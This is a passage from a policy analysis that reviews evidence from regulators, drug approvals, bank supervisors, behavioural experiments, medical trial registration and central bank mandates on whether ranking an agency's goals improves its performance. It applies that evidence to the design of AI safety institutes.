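With funding and political leaning held constant, including clarity reduces the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2. Clarity therefore accounts for about 14% of the gap:

(9.5 − 8.2) / 9.5 ≈ 0.14

The proportion depends on how Carrigan measures clarity. It rises to about 19% when he uses the full range of answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and falls to about 9% when he adds questions about whether managers communicate goals and review progress. Most of the gap remains unexplained in every version. His case study of the Minerals Management Service, the former US regulator of offshore drilling, suggests the difficulty of coordinating different tasks may explain some of the rest.

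The estimated effect of clarity disappears when Carrigan compares agencies within the same department. Clarity may therefore be a sign of something else about a department, such as good senior leadership, that raises scores by itself. But the estimate is too imprecise to show whether clarity matters within a department. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ten percentage points more clarity runs from about −8 to +9 points, which includes the +4.8 estimated without accounting for departments.

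Even on the more favourable estimate, clearer goals would improve performance only slightly. If a priority statement made staff at a multiple-purpose regulator as clear about its goals as staff elsewhere, clarity would rise by about three percentage points. If clarity causes better performance, the agency's score would then rise by about 1.5 points out of 100. A statement might help more than this, because the survey question does not measure whether staff know which goal takes priority in a conflict. A safety inspector may know exactly how inspections serve the agency's goals without knowing whether the agency would accept lower production to prevent an accident.

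Another weakness of the study is that most of the 106 agencies in the comparison group did not regulate at all, since only 11 agencies were pure regulators. For a government deciding whether to relieve a regulator of its second task, comparing multiple-purpose regulators with pure ones would be more useful. That gap is larger, at 15.4 points, but with so few pure regulators the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 30.

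Conservative agencies also scored higher in the grading, which the George W. Bush administration ran. A shift towards conservative views roughly equal to the difference between the Labor Department and the Interior Department was associated with 11 extra points, more than the gap between multiple-purpose regulators and other agencies. Conservative agencies may have performed better, but graders may also have preferred their work. Carrigan adjusted for political leaning, but the ratings he used, from a survey of academics, journalists and think-tank staff, were often available only for whole departments.

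The scores measure whether agencies met goals that they had helped to set, so a cautious agency could score well by setting easy ones. Carrigan argues that this probably did not distort the comparison, because examiners graded regulatory and other programmes separately and the rules for setting goals required outside consultation. The scores still have little bearing on accountability or capture, because a regulator that met all its targets could have chosen targets that suited the industry.

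### Helping and restraining the same companies

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. Staff at agencies that had to both support and restrain the same target were less sure how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities, which helped to explain the poor performance. The Minerals Management Service, which promoted offshore drilling while policing its safety, is a well-known example of such an agency.

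This finding distinguishes two kinds of conflict in AI oversight. The American centre at NIST defends developers against foreign regulation and also tests their models for dangers, so it both supports and restrains the same companies. An institute that tests models for both cyber-attack skills and bias may have to choose between the two when money is short, but both tasks restrain developers, so its staff face less of a contradiction. If Carrigan's result applies to AI, governments should worry more about the conflict between promoting and policing companies than about how many risks an institute tests for.

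Carrigan warns that putting some goals ahead of others can lead an agency to neglect the rest, and that separating conflicting tasks within an agency can cause coordination failures. He advises leaders to concentrate reform on agencies with conflicts of this kind, since many agencies pursue several goals without much trouble. He compares agencies by how many programmes they have and how those programmes conflict, not by whether they rank their goals, so his comparisons can't show whether the neglect caused by ranking would do more harm than the confusion it replaced.

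### Drug approvals before a deadline

Studies of a single agency avoid the problem of comparing very different organisations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve useful medicines quickly and keep dangerous ones off the market. Since 1992 it has had review deadlines agreed with the pharmaceutical industry, which pays fees towards the cost of reviews. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. Fees covered about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on reviews that year.

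In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of drug approvals in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry the agency's strongest warning, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five of the warnings, but replied that many were also missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005: 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The rate near deadlines was about three times as high, not almost five times. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors make a large difference.

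Reviewers may have hurried and missed dangers. But a drug with worrying trial results also takes longer to assess, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. Such drugs could account for some of the difference even if nobody rushed.

Later research supports the link but does not settle its cause. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used richer data and found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that these decisions were associated with more safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the result. The agency's critics may discount the comment because Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist at the time of the 2008 dispute, though his job there does not make it wrong.

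Regulators also seem to rush when no law sets a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that about 20% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the most rushed ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators were trying to meet internal end-of-period production targets. The difficulty of the drugs is a less convincing explanation for the safety problems here, because a drug's dangers have no obvious connection with the date of a national holiday.

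A deadline can change which goal wins in practice, even though it isn't a priority statement and doesn't specify what reviewers should do when they need more time to be sure that a drug is safe. The FDA could count late decisions every month, but the harm from a hasty approval might not appear for years. The multitask model predicts this problem. If a government required an AI institute to finish each test within 30 days, the deadline could undermine a published ranking that put safety first, unless the ranking let staff miss the deadline when they found something worrying.

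The fees and negotiated deadlines also gave drug companies some influence over which goal the agency measured. Patients wanted faster approvals too, so this influence alone does not prove that the companies had captured the agency.

### Bank supervisors over four decades

An agency's priorities can also drift when it faces no deadline. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior*, a 2024 article, examines three US bank supervisors: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. All three must keep banks sound and enforce consumer protection law, and the article argues that legislators left unclear which goal takes priority. It uses the supervisors' annual reports from the 1960s to 2006 to trace how they organised their staff and how often they examined banks for each purpose.

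In the 1960s and 1970s, the supervisors first resisted their new consumer protection duties and then accepted them. In the 1980s, changes in the law forced them to dismantle some of this work, while a banking crisis and a government that favoured deregulation transformed the industry. The supervisors briefly rebuilt the work after the crisis ended in the early 1990s, then gradually gave it less priority in the years before the subprime mortgage crisis.

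The article attributes these changes to each agency's history, the political environment and financial crises. It also challenges the view that governments' division of work between regulators was an important cause of regulatory failure. The supervisors could shape their own departments and decide how to use their examiners, so priorities could differ considerably under the same formal structure.

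A published ranking might have slowed the last decline by giving consumer groups a text to cite against the supervisors. It would have helped less in the 1980s, when legislators changed the law, because they could have changed the ranking too. The article includes no bank supervisor with a published ranking, so it can't test either possibility. A shift in priorities also doesn't prove capture or political redirection, since a supervisor may have good reasons to focus on banks' soundness when many are failing.

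The method would be useful for studying AI institutes, whose annual reports could show how many staff test for each kind of harm and how often. If an institute publicly put safety first but moved most of its testers to projects that helped companies sell their products, the figures would show the change even if its mission page stayed the same.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares agencies that have a published ranking of their goals with agencies that don't. Chun and Rainey counted goals, Carrigan compared agencies with different combinations of tasks, and the studies of drug regulators and bank supervisors followed decisions under mandates without classifying the mandates by whether they ranked goals. Together, the studies show that unclear goals often accompany poor performance and that priorities respond to pressure, but they don't show whether a priority statement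 would improve performance or make priorities less responsive to pressure.

Research on companies comes a little closer to testing the effect of clear priorities. *The Impact of Organizational Goal Setting on the Industrial Munificence-goal Attainment Relationship* examined how many goals chief executives set, and how they prioritised them, at 277 small and medium-sized firms in four countries. Executives needed a longer list of goals with a clear order of priority to take advantage of good conditions in their industry. This suggests that having many goals need not be harmful if people know which come first, which a simple count of goals would not show. But the study measured satisfaction with how far the firm had met its goals. A company's priorities also need not be public, and its chief executive can change them without answering to a legislature.

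Comparing existing agencies might not reveal the effect of a ranking, even if researchers collected the right data. Suppose half of Carrigan's 144 agencies had published a ranking. Their scores vary so much that a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if the effect were at least 9 points, which is about as large as the entire gap for multiple-purpose regulators. Detecting an improvement of 1.5 points, the amount his clarity estimate implies, would take more than 2,800 agencies in each group.

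## Experiments and trial records on fixing criteria in advance

Experimenters can fix the criteria for some people, let others choose their own, and compare the decisions, which is rarely possible with existing agencies. Their results suggest that people readily change which goal they treat as important once they see whom the evidence favours, and that committing to criteria beforehand can prevent this. Medical trials provide a larger record from organisations with money and reputations at stake, but that record gives less reason to think commitments hold when nobody enforces them.

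### Changing goals to suit the evidence

Danish city councillors regularly decide whether private firms should run public services, and most have strong views about this. Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues used those views to test whether politicians change their goals when they dislike the evidence, in *How Do Elected Officials Evaluate Performance?* (2018, corrected 2019). Julian Christensen describes the experiment in his dissertation, *Let's look at the facts*. In late 2014, 988 councillors each saw a table of invented figures for two schools and said which performed better overall. One school had better test scores and the other had happier pupils, so the answer implied a choice between the two goals. Some councillors saw only the names "school A" and "school B", while others were told that one school was public and the other private.

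When the schools had neutral names, councillors who favoured the public sector tended to put wellbeing first, and those who favoured private provision tended to put test scores first. The pattern reversed among councillors who learned that the school with the better test scores was public. The vast majority of public-sector supporters in this group put test scores first, while supporters of private provision moved towards wellbeing.

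Each councillor saw only one table, so the researchers inferred the switch from differences between groups. Some councillors may have named the kind of school they liked without reconsidering their goals. The distinction matters little for an oversight body, because in both cases councillors could use the unranked goals as a respectable reason for the answer they preferred. An institute can do the same if it chooses its weights after seeing the scores.

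In *Why Decision-Makers May Learn More From a Less Comprehensive Performance Measurement System*, a conference paper on the experiment, Christensen and his colleagues advise organisations to prioritise what is important and leave out indicators that are not central to their mission. That is a reasonable inference, but the experiment did not test it, since none of the councillors received a ranking or a shorter list. The switching is not limited to Danish councillors, as Lerusse and Van de Walle (2023) also found it in a survey experiment with 4,248 public officials, reported in *Public officials’ interpretation of conflicting performance information*.

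Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether committing to hiring criteria in advance reduces discrimination in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one study, they described applicants for the job of police chief as either streetwise or well educated. Participants rated education as more important to the job when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it. They adjusted their definition of a good police chief to fit the man, though they did not think that men and women had different strengths. In another study, discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

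This is the most direct experimental support for a priority statement, though it comes from hypothetical hiring decisions in which nobody had a job or a budget to lose. It also helped that participants did not know whom their criteria would favour when they committed to them. Ministers and developers who argue over an AI institute's ranking of goals know that putting innovation first would favour developers. A statement fixed in advance could stop officials from tailoring their goals to a particular model, but it would not remove a bias they already had when they wrote it.

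### When having to explain helps

A duty to explain conflicts works through a different mechanism: people think harder because they will have to justify themselves. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn that they will have to answer to someone before they form an opinion. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement, and if its own views are unknown.

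People tend to move towards what their audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to look for arguments in their own defence if they have already committed themselves. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* (2024) recounts an early demonstration by Tetlock that timing matters. People usually give too much weight to the first evidence they see. This bias disappeared when they knew from the start that they would have to justify their judgement, but being told after they had seen the evidence had no effect.

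Politicians seldom meet these conditions, because they take public positions before they see any evidence. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested the effect of requiring people to justify their judgements. Danish councillors and members of the public saw how many users of two elder care suppliers were satisfied and dissatisfied, and had to say which supplier had performed better. The correct answer was the supplier with 83% of its users satisfied, compared with about 75% for the other. Some respondents knew beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed.

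The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer when one supplier was public and the other private:

| Group | Had to justify the answer | Evidence most unwelcome | Evidence most welcome | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | No | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors | Yes | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public | No | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Having to justify their answers made the councillors more biased. It seems to have made the public less biased, but that result is weaker (*p* = 0.09) and loses statistical significance when the analysis includes people who failed an attention check. In a related experiment, having to justify their answers made the councillors spend 21% longer reading the evidence, so they weren't being lazy, but they may have used some of that time to look for reasons to discount it.

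The councillors' result came from the experienced politicians. The demand increased bias among those with at least five years in office but had no effect on those elected within the previous year. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and more often cited local conditions when they didn't. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend fixed positions, but they did not design the study to test this.

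In another experiment in *Let's look at the facts*, councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre on one, three or five kinds of treatment. One centre was better at every treatment shown. The councillors' attitudes distorted their answers more when they saw five results than when they saw one, even though five should have been harder to deny. The table may have overloaded them. An AI institute therefore can't assume that a minister will be less likely to misread a longer report.

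Closer attention to evidence does not always change a decision. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* reports an experiment in which 1,291 Belgian politicians read about a school's performance and decided whether to make it a priority. Those who had to justify their decision paid more attention to the evidence, but the amount of attention did not affect the decision. The order of the evidence made no difference, so there was no order bias for the justification requirement to correct.

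For AI oversight, these findings favour telling staff before testing begins that they will have to explain themselves, and having them write for readers whose preferences they do not know. An institute that explains itself only to a minister who has already promised a smooth launch has an incentive to write what the minister wants to read.

### Paying factory workers for quantity

Explanations and criteria may matter less than rewards, as the multitask model predicts. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the model on workers in five Chinese factories who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and parts for navigation devices. According to their 2015 working paper, the factories counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of it, and did not record who had made a faulty item. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check everything.

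All 126 workers spent one round with a bonus for output above an hourly target and another with only a letter that encouraged them to work hard. The bonus added about 40% to their basic pay, and they produced about 16% more with it than with the letter alone. The average defect rate also rose from 1.2% to 1.6%, a marginally significant difference (*p* = 0.06). The estimated increase in the defect rate was 72% in regressions that compared each worker's results across rounds. The raw averages are probably a better guide to its size, because about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects and the researchers had to replace those zeros with a tiny number before taking logarithms. They report that the choice of number did not affect the results.

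The effect depended on how the factory normally paid its workers:

| Usual pay | Change in output with the bonus | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97% |
| Payment per item | +3.7% | Not statistically significant |

Workers already paid per item had probably been working close to their limit. Staff at public institutes usually have fixed salaries, so they resemble the group that responded strongly. The comparison is loose, since few institutes could offer a bonus worth 40% of salary.

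The factory workers knew that quality mattered, but they sacrificed some of it when they were paid only for quantity. The factories still benefited, because the extra output exceeded the extra defects. An institute that rewarded its staff for each report might not benefit, since the harm from one missed hazard could outweigh the value of many additional reports.

Making the neglected goal visible may reduce the problem without any change in pay. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, where managers could observe quality and a bonus for quantity did not lower it. They also cite a study of academic referees who were paid for reviewing papers by a deadline. The referees became faster without giving editors worse recommendations, although their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. By the same logic, an AI institute could publish how many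 staff-days it spends searching for unknown hazards, even if it can't measure the results.

### Main outcomes in medical trials

A medical trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. Researchers name one or a few of these as the primary outcome, by which they will judge the treatment. If they could choose it afterwards, a useless drug would often seem to work. Suppose that a drug has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, and that each has a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is:

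1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Public registers are meant to prevent this. Researchers enter the primary outcome before the trial, and anyone can later compare the entry with the published article.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined the effect in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the main American register opened, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

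Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor a change in the use of placebos explained the decline. About half of the later trials reported a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which their researchers might have presented as the main result under the old rules. But comparing the two periods cannot isolate the effect of registration. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Registration probably caused some of the 49-percentage-point decline, but the comparison does not justify attributing all of it to registration.

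For *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked whether researchers reported the outcomes they had specified in advance. They compared every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks with its protocol or register entry. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the specified primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five outcomes per trial without declaring them as additions. Goldacre's team judged that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction letter.

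Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, and the reporting guidelines that all five journals endorsed allow it if the article discloses and explains the change. The rules therefore require researchers to commit to outcomes in advance and explain any departures, but researchers often departed from their commitments without explanation. The journals did little to enforce the rules. They published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and the share published ranged from none to all, depending on the journal. Some editors misunderstood the guidelines their journals had endorsed.

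COMPare is good evidence that advance commitments make departures visible, because a small team without legal powers could find them by comparing public documents. It also illustrates Bovens's point that accountability requires a forum able to pass judgement and impose consequences. The journals were best placed to do so, but each correction would have meant admitting that their own checks had failed. A parliamentary committee that had championed an AI institute might be just as reluctant to publicise the institute's lapses.

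Registration doesn't stop a company from picking a favourable outcome measure at the start. A drug company can promise in advance to measure cholesterol instead of deaths, keep its promise, and still leave doctors uncertain whether the drug saves lives. Similarly, an AI institute could follow a ranking of priorities that industry had shaped.

### Preregistering AI evaluations

An AI evaluator has at least as many choices to make as a medical researcher, including the prompts, the model's tools, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. If a model completes a simulated cyber-attack in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can truthfully report the 5% figure to reassure people or the 92% figure to alarm them.

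Preregistration would require the evaluator to deposit a dated plan that settles these choices before testing. In 2020, organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked researchers to submit plans for review before running their experiments. Jake Hofman and colleagues later offered a short template for machine learning research in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023). Both efforts concerned research papers, where the main risk is an inflated claim of success. Safety tests also carry the risk of understated findings, since a developer may prefer the test to find nothing.

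*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, describes a practice similar to outcome switching. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Developers who can test many versions and publish only the best score benefit from luck. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues proposed that the site stop developers from withdrawing scores and limit the number of private versions. These rules would achieve part of what preregistration does, because developers could no longer hide unfavourable results.

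If the institute published the full plan for a safety test, the developer could train the model on the test, a problem that drug trials do not have. The institute could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan that reveals nothing useful about its contents. When the institute later released the plan, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text had not changed. An evaluator's contract with the developer would still have to permit that release.

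A rigid plan could also do harm if it discouraged testers from reporting unexpected findings. In the invented case of the water plant, a plan limited to cyber-attacks would not have mentioned biased rankings of job applicants. The institute should be free to report such a finding and label it as unplanned, much as medical researchers report unexpected side effects.

No experiment appears to have compared preregistered AI evaluations with ordinary ones. An institute could run one cheaply by preregistering a random half of its tests and asking outside reviewers to count unexplained changes in all of them. For a fair comparison, it would need to keep a confidential record of the original plans for the other half. Even a successful trial would concern only how the institute measures dangers. Preregistration fixes what counts as a dangerous result, but it does not determine whether safety should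 prevail over innovation unless the plan also states what the institute will do with each result.

### From individuals to institutions

Most of the experiments tested people individually, without colleagues who might object or superiors they might want to please. An institute can ask a second team to score the same test, which might reduce the biases the experiments found. Its staff may also behave more like judges than councillors. Christensen and Moynihan cite research in which judges and lawyers were less biased than the public when they assessed legal material, perhaps because of their training and the demands of their work. Technical staff with a strong professional culture might benefit from a duty to explain, even if the ministers above them became more defensive.

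Officials who have already made a decision also have a reason to defend it, but the evidence for this bias is weaker. *Let's look at the facts* reports nine tests in which political science students in Aarhus rated information about degree courses as more important when it favoured their own university, but only one difference was statistically significant. The students had little at stake, whereas an institute that had publicly cleared a model might find it much harder to treat later evidence fairly.

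The evidence from medical trials applies to AI oversight bodies better than the laboratory studies do, because sponsors, universities and journals all have something to lose from an unwelcome result. But a trial's primary outcome is usually specific enough to check, whereas two honest readers could disagree about whether an institute had put "safety first". A statement of priorities limited to one kind of decision, such as whether to release attack methods, would be easier to audit the way Goldacre's team audited trials.

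None of these studies gave anyone a minister's power to rewrite an AI institute's criteria, cut its budget or replace its director. Trial registers offer a partial precedent, because researchers can amend an entry but the register keeps the earlier versions with their dates. A public archive of an institute's priority statements could likewise keep every version a minister replaced.

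## Central banks with ranked and unranked goals

Central banks are the closest thing to a natural experiment on stated priorities because they do similar work with the same main tool, the interest rate, but only some of their mandates rank price stability above employment. Statisticians also publish the results every month or quarter. The comparison gives some support to public numerical targets, but little to the idea that ranking the goals keeps inflation lower.

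### Four written mandates

The European Union's treaties make price stability the "primary objective" of the European Central Bank (ECB). The bank must also support the Union's general economic policies, whose aims include growth and full employment, but only "without prejudice to the objective of price stability". The treaties don't define price stability, so the ECB chose its own target. Since 2021, that target has been 2% inflation over the medium term.

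British law ranks the Bank of England's goals in a similar order. The Bank must maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, sets the inflation target, which is also 2%. The ranking applies to interest rates, while the Bank's supervisory arm has its own goals, including growth as a secondary goal.

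US law requires the Federal Reserve to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Economists usually call this a dual mandate, because long-term rates tend to stay moderate when prices are stable. The law does not rank the goals, and readers disagree about what this implies. The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) describes the two main goals as equally weighted, while BSE Focus' *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks*, a summary of economic research, describes the Federal Reserve's main objective as promoting employment in a context of price stability. Under its published strategy, the Federal Reserve settles conflicts between the goals case by case rather than by ranking them, considering how far it is from each goal and how long each gap would take to close.

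A 1989 New Zealand law made price stability the only goal of monetary policy. When it took effect in February 1990, the country became the first to formally adopt inflation targeting, according to McDermott and Williams. A law passed in 2018 added a second goal, "supporting maximum sustainable employment", without ranking the two. In December 2023, the New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Bill* removed the employment goal. New Zealand therefore offers a comparison between one goal and two unranked goals, but it has never had a law that kept both goals and put price stability first.

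### When price stability and employment conflict

A ranking matters only if the goals require different decisions, and for central banks they often don't. If households suddenly spend much more, inflation rises and employment rises above the level the economy can sustain. A higher interest rate corrects both. A jump in the price of imported oil is harder to deal with because it both raises prices and reduces output. A higher interest rate then brings inflation down but reduces employment further.

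Economists describe this choice with a loss function, a formula for the harm that the bank should minimise:

loss = (inflation − 2)² + *λ* × (output gap)²

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below its sustainable level, and *λ* is the weight on economic activity. Suppose an oil shock adds four percentage points to inflation, and each 1% of lost output takes half a point off again. The best policy depends on the weight:

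| Weight on activity (*λ*) | Output gap | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8% | 2% |
| 0.25 | −4% | 4% |
| 1 | −1.6% | 5.2% |

A weight of zero on output is equivalent to a strict ranking, under which the bank would cause a slump of 8% to keep inflation exactly on target. No modern central bank behaves like that. Mandates and targets that refer to the "medium term" let a bank bring inflation down over several years. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* cites a study of 36 inflation-targeting frameworks by Dąbrowski and colleagues (2025), which found that most countries practise a flexible version that also gives weight to stabilising output. McDermott and Williams write that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand became more flexible once people believed it would meet its inflation goal. A reader who knew only the ranking in a bank's mandate would therefore have trouble predicting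 its response to an oil shock.

In *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks*, Debortoli, Kim and colleagues (2019) concluded that a simple loss function serves the public best when it puts a high weight on economic activity, sometimes higher than the weight on inflation. One reason is that stabilising economic activity also stabilises other things that affect people's welfare. Earlier research had mostly suggested that a central bank need only stabilise inflation, and that concentrating on activity could do harm.

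If Debortoli and colleagues are right, a central bank that took a "prices first" mandate literally could leave people worse off. Their result comes from a model of the economy rather than a comparison of banks with different mandates. It counts against ranking prices first, but not against stating priorities, since a government could publish a high weight on economic activity in advance.

### Numerical targets across countries

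In the largest relevant comparison, *Quantitative Goals for Monetary Policy*, Fatás, Mihov and Rose (2004) studied 42 countries from 1960 to 2000. They recorded whether each country had an official numerical target for its exchange rate, money supply or inflation, and whether it met the target. They adjusted for openness to trade, the government's budget balance, the business cycle, income per person and the size of the economy.

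Inflation was about 16 percentage points lower in years when a country had a numerical target, and about five points lower still when it met the target. Having a target mattered more than which kind it was. Fatás and colleagues attribute the benefit to transparency, because anyone can check a number without much personal judgement.

The 16-point estimate falls considerably without Chile, Israel, Mexico, Turkey and Uruguay, each of which had inflation above 100% at some point. When Fatás and colleagues used five-year averages instead of annual figures, leaving out those five countries made the effect statistically insignificant. Governments that dislike inflation may also be more likely to adopt a target. Fatás and colleagues tried to correct for this by using features of each country's political system and education to predict which countries would have targets. The estimated effect tripled,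 which they took as a sign that the correction worked badly.

Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, found much less benefit among rich countries. They compared seven countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with 13 that did not. They counted a target only once it was both public and in force, since many of the supposed benefits depend on people knowing about it.

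| Group | Average inflation from 1985 until targeting began | Average inflation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries with inflation targets | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 13 countries without them | 3.7% | 1.9% |

For the countries without targets, Ball and Sheridan started the later period in 1993, the average date at which the others began.

Inflation fell by 2.2 percentage points more in the countries with targets. But those countries had started with higher inflation, and unusually high inflation tends to fall whatever a government does, partly because some of its causes are temporary. Ball and Sheridan estimated that each extra point of initial inflation went with an extra fall of 0.78 points. The gap of 2.1 points at the start therefore explains about 1.65 of the 2.2 points:

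2.2 − (0.78 × 2.1) ≈ 0.55

The remaining 0.55 points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). Targets also had no detectable effect on long-term interest rates, which should have fallen if investors had come to expect lower inflation.

Geraats replies, using simulations, that these tests are too weak to detect an effect even if inflation targeting works well. The objection is reasonable, since the study covers only 20 countries. The study is better evidence that the early claims for inflation targets were too confident than that targets do nothing. Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel, who are more favourable to targets, also report that countries with them did no better on inflation than Germany or the United States.

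Anyone who evaluates AI oversight bodies faces the same problem. A government is most likely to rewrite an institute's mandate after a scandal, when the institute's performance looks unusually bad. Performance would probably improve somewhat even without a new mandate, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the priority statement.

Neither study tests the effect of ranking. A country can have a public inflation target or ranked goals without having both. Australia was among Ball and Sheridan's countries with inflation targets, but its law listed price stability, full employment and economic prosperity without ranking them. Germany was among those without targets, but its central bank had to support the government's economic policy only as far as this did not interfere with protecting the currency.

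### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The surge in prices after the pandemic put all four mandates under strain at about the same time:

| Central bank | Order of goals at the time | First increase in interest rates | Peak annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Unranked | October 2021 | 7.3% |
| Bank of England | Prices first | December 2021 | 11.1% |
| US Federal Reserve | Unranked | March 2022 | 9.1% |
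| European Central Bank | Prices first | July 2022 | 10.6% |

New Zealand's bank, whose goals were unranked, raised rates first, and the ECB, whose mandate puts prices first, raised them last. If a ranking made banks act sooner, the ECB should not have been last. Inflation also peaked higher under both banks with ranked goals, but this doesn't mean that ranking made inflation worse. Europe depended more on Russian gas, and the euro area's economy recovered later than New Zealand's. Any effect of the ranking was too small to stand out against such differences.

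The most detailed argument about a single mandate comes from New Zealand. The Reserve Bank reviewed its own decisions in 2022 and concluded that its two goals had not conflicted, because employment had not been too high when inflation was weak and had been above its sustainable level when inflation was strong. But in September 2025 its chief economist, Paul Conway, said in MPA's *RBNZ reports strong progress on post-COVID monetary policy reforms* that raising rates faster might have reduced inflation earlier but could have conflicted with the employment goal in force at the time.

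A year later, David Archer, a former assistant governor of the Reserve Bank, and Athanasios Orphanides, a professor at MIT, published an independent review of the bank's decisions from 2020 to 2022. They praised its early response to the pandemic but found that it kept the stimulus going for too long. They also found that the dual mandate added "scope for discretion" and guided the bank's committee to focus less on price stability, according to Farrar's *What the Reserve Bank got wrong and right with the Covid-19 response* (2026). 1News' *Reserve Bank too slow to lift rates in Covid boom* (2026) reports that the reviewers considered the mandate only one of several factors.

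By mid-2022, inflation had reached 7.3% and unemployment had been as low as 3.2%, so raising rates served both goals. The mandate could have mattered more in 2020 and early 2021, when nobody knew how strong the recovery would be. Staff who had to protect employment then had a legitimate reason to wait. Unranked goals would be expected to cause this kind of delay, but the ECB waited longer without that reason. New Zealand's bank also raised its rate from 0.25% to 5.5% between October 2021 and May 2023, while its goals were still unranked. Inflation returned to the 1–3% target range by September 2024, after the mandate changed, but the bank had taken most of the action to lower it before the change.

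The review's politics are another reason for caution. Nicola Willis, the finance minister who commissioned it, had already removed the employment goal, and the opposition Labour Party questioned the motive for publishing the findings about six weeks before an election.

### Dropping a goal against the Treasury's advice

New Zealand's officials had compared two of the main remedies, ranking goals and dropping one, before Parliament chose between them. The Treasury's 2023 paper considered removing the employment goal from the law, keeping it but making it secondary in the finance minister's written instructions to the bank, or suspending it by government order for up to a year. The Treasury rated each option on five criteria:

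| Criterion | Drop the goal | Rank it second | Suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on price stability | ++ | + | + |
| A lasting legal framework | − | ++ | + |
| Speed and ease | 0 | + | + |
| International practice | 0 | + | − |
| Market and public confidence | + | + | −− |

If each plus or minus counts as one point, ranking scores 6, dropping the goal 2 and suspending it 0. The Treasury did not add up the ratings. It gave most weight to the first two criteria, where ranking also leads, with 3 points to 1 for dropping the goal, and it recommended ranking. The government dropped the goal anyway because two of the governing parties, National and ACT, had promised to do so before the 2023 election.

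In Scoop's *Government Renews RBNZ Focus On Inflation*, Willis argued that "with no hierarchy of objectives" the dual mandate had raised the risk of a policy error. The Treasury's option would have supplied the missing ranking. The Treasury acknowledged that dropping the employment goal would send a stronger signal about price stability, but it expected neither change to make much difference to interest rates, except in the rare cases where the two goals conflict.

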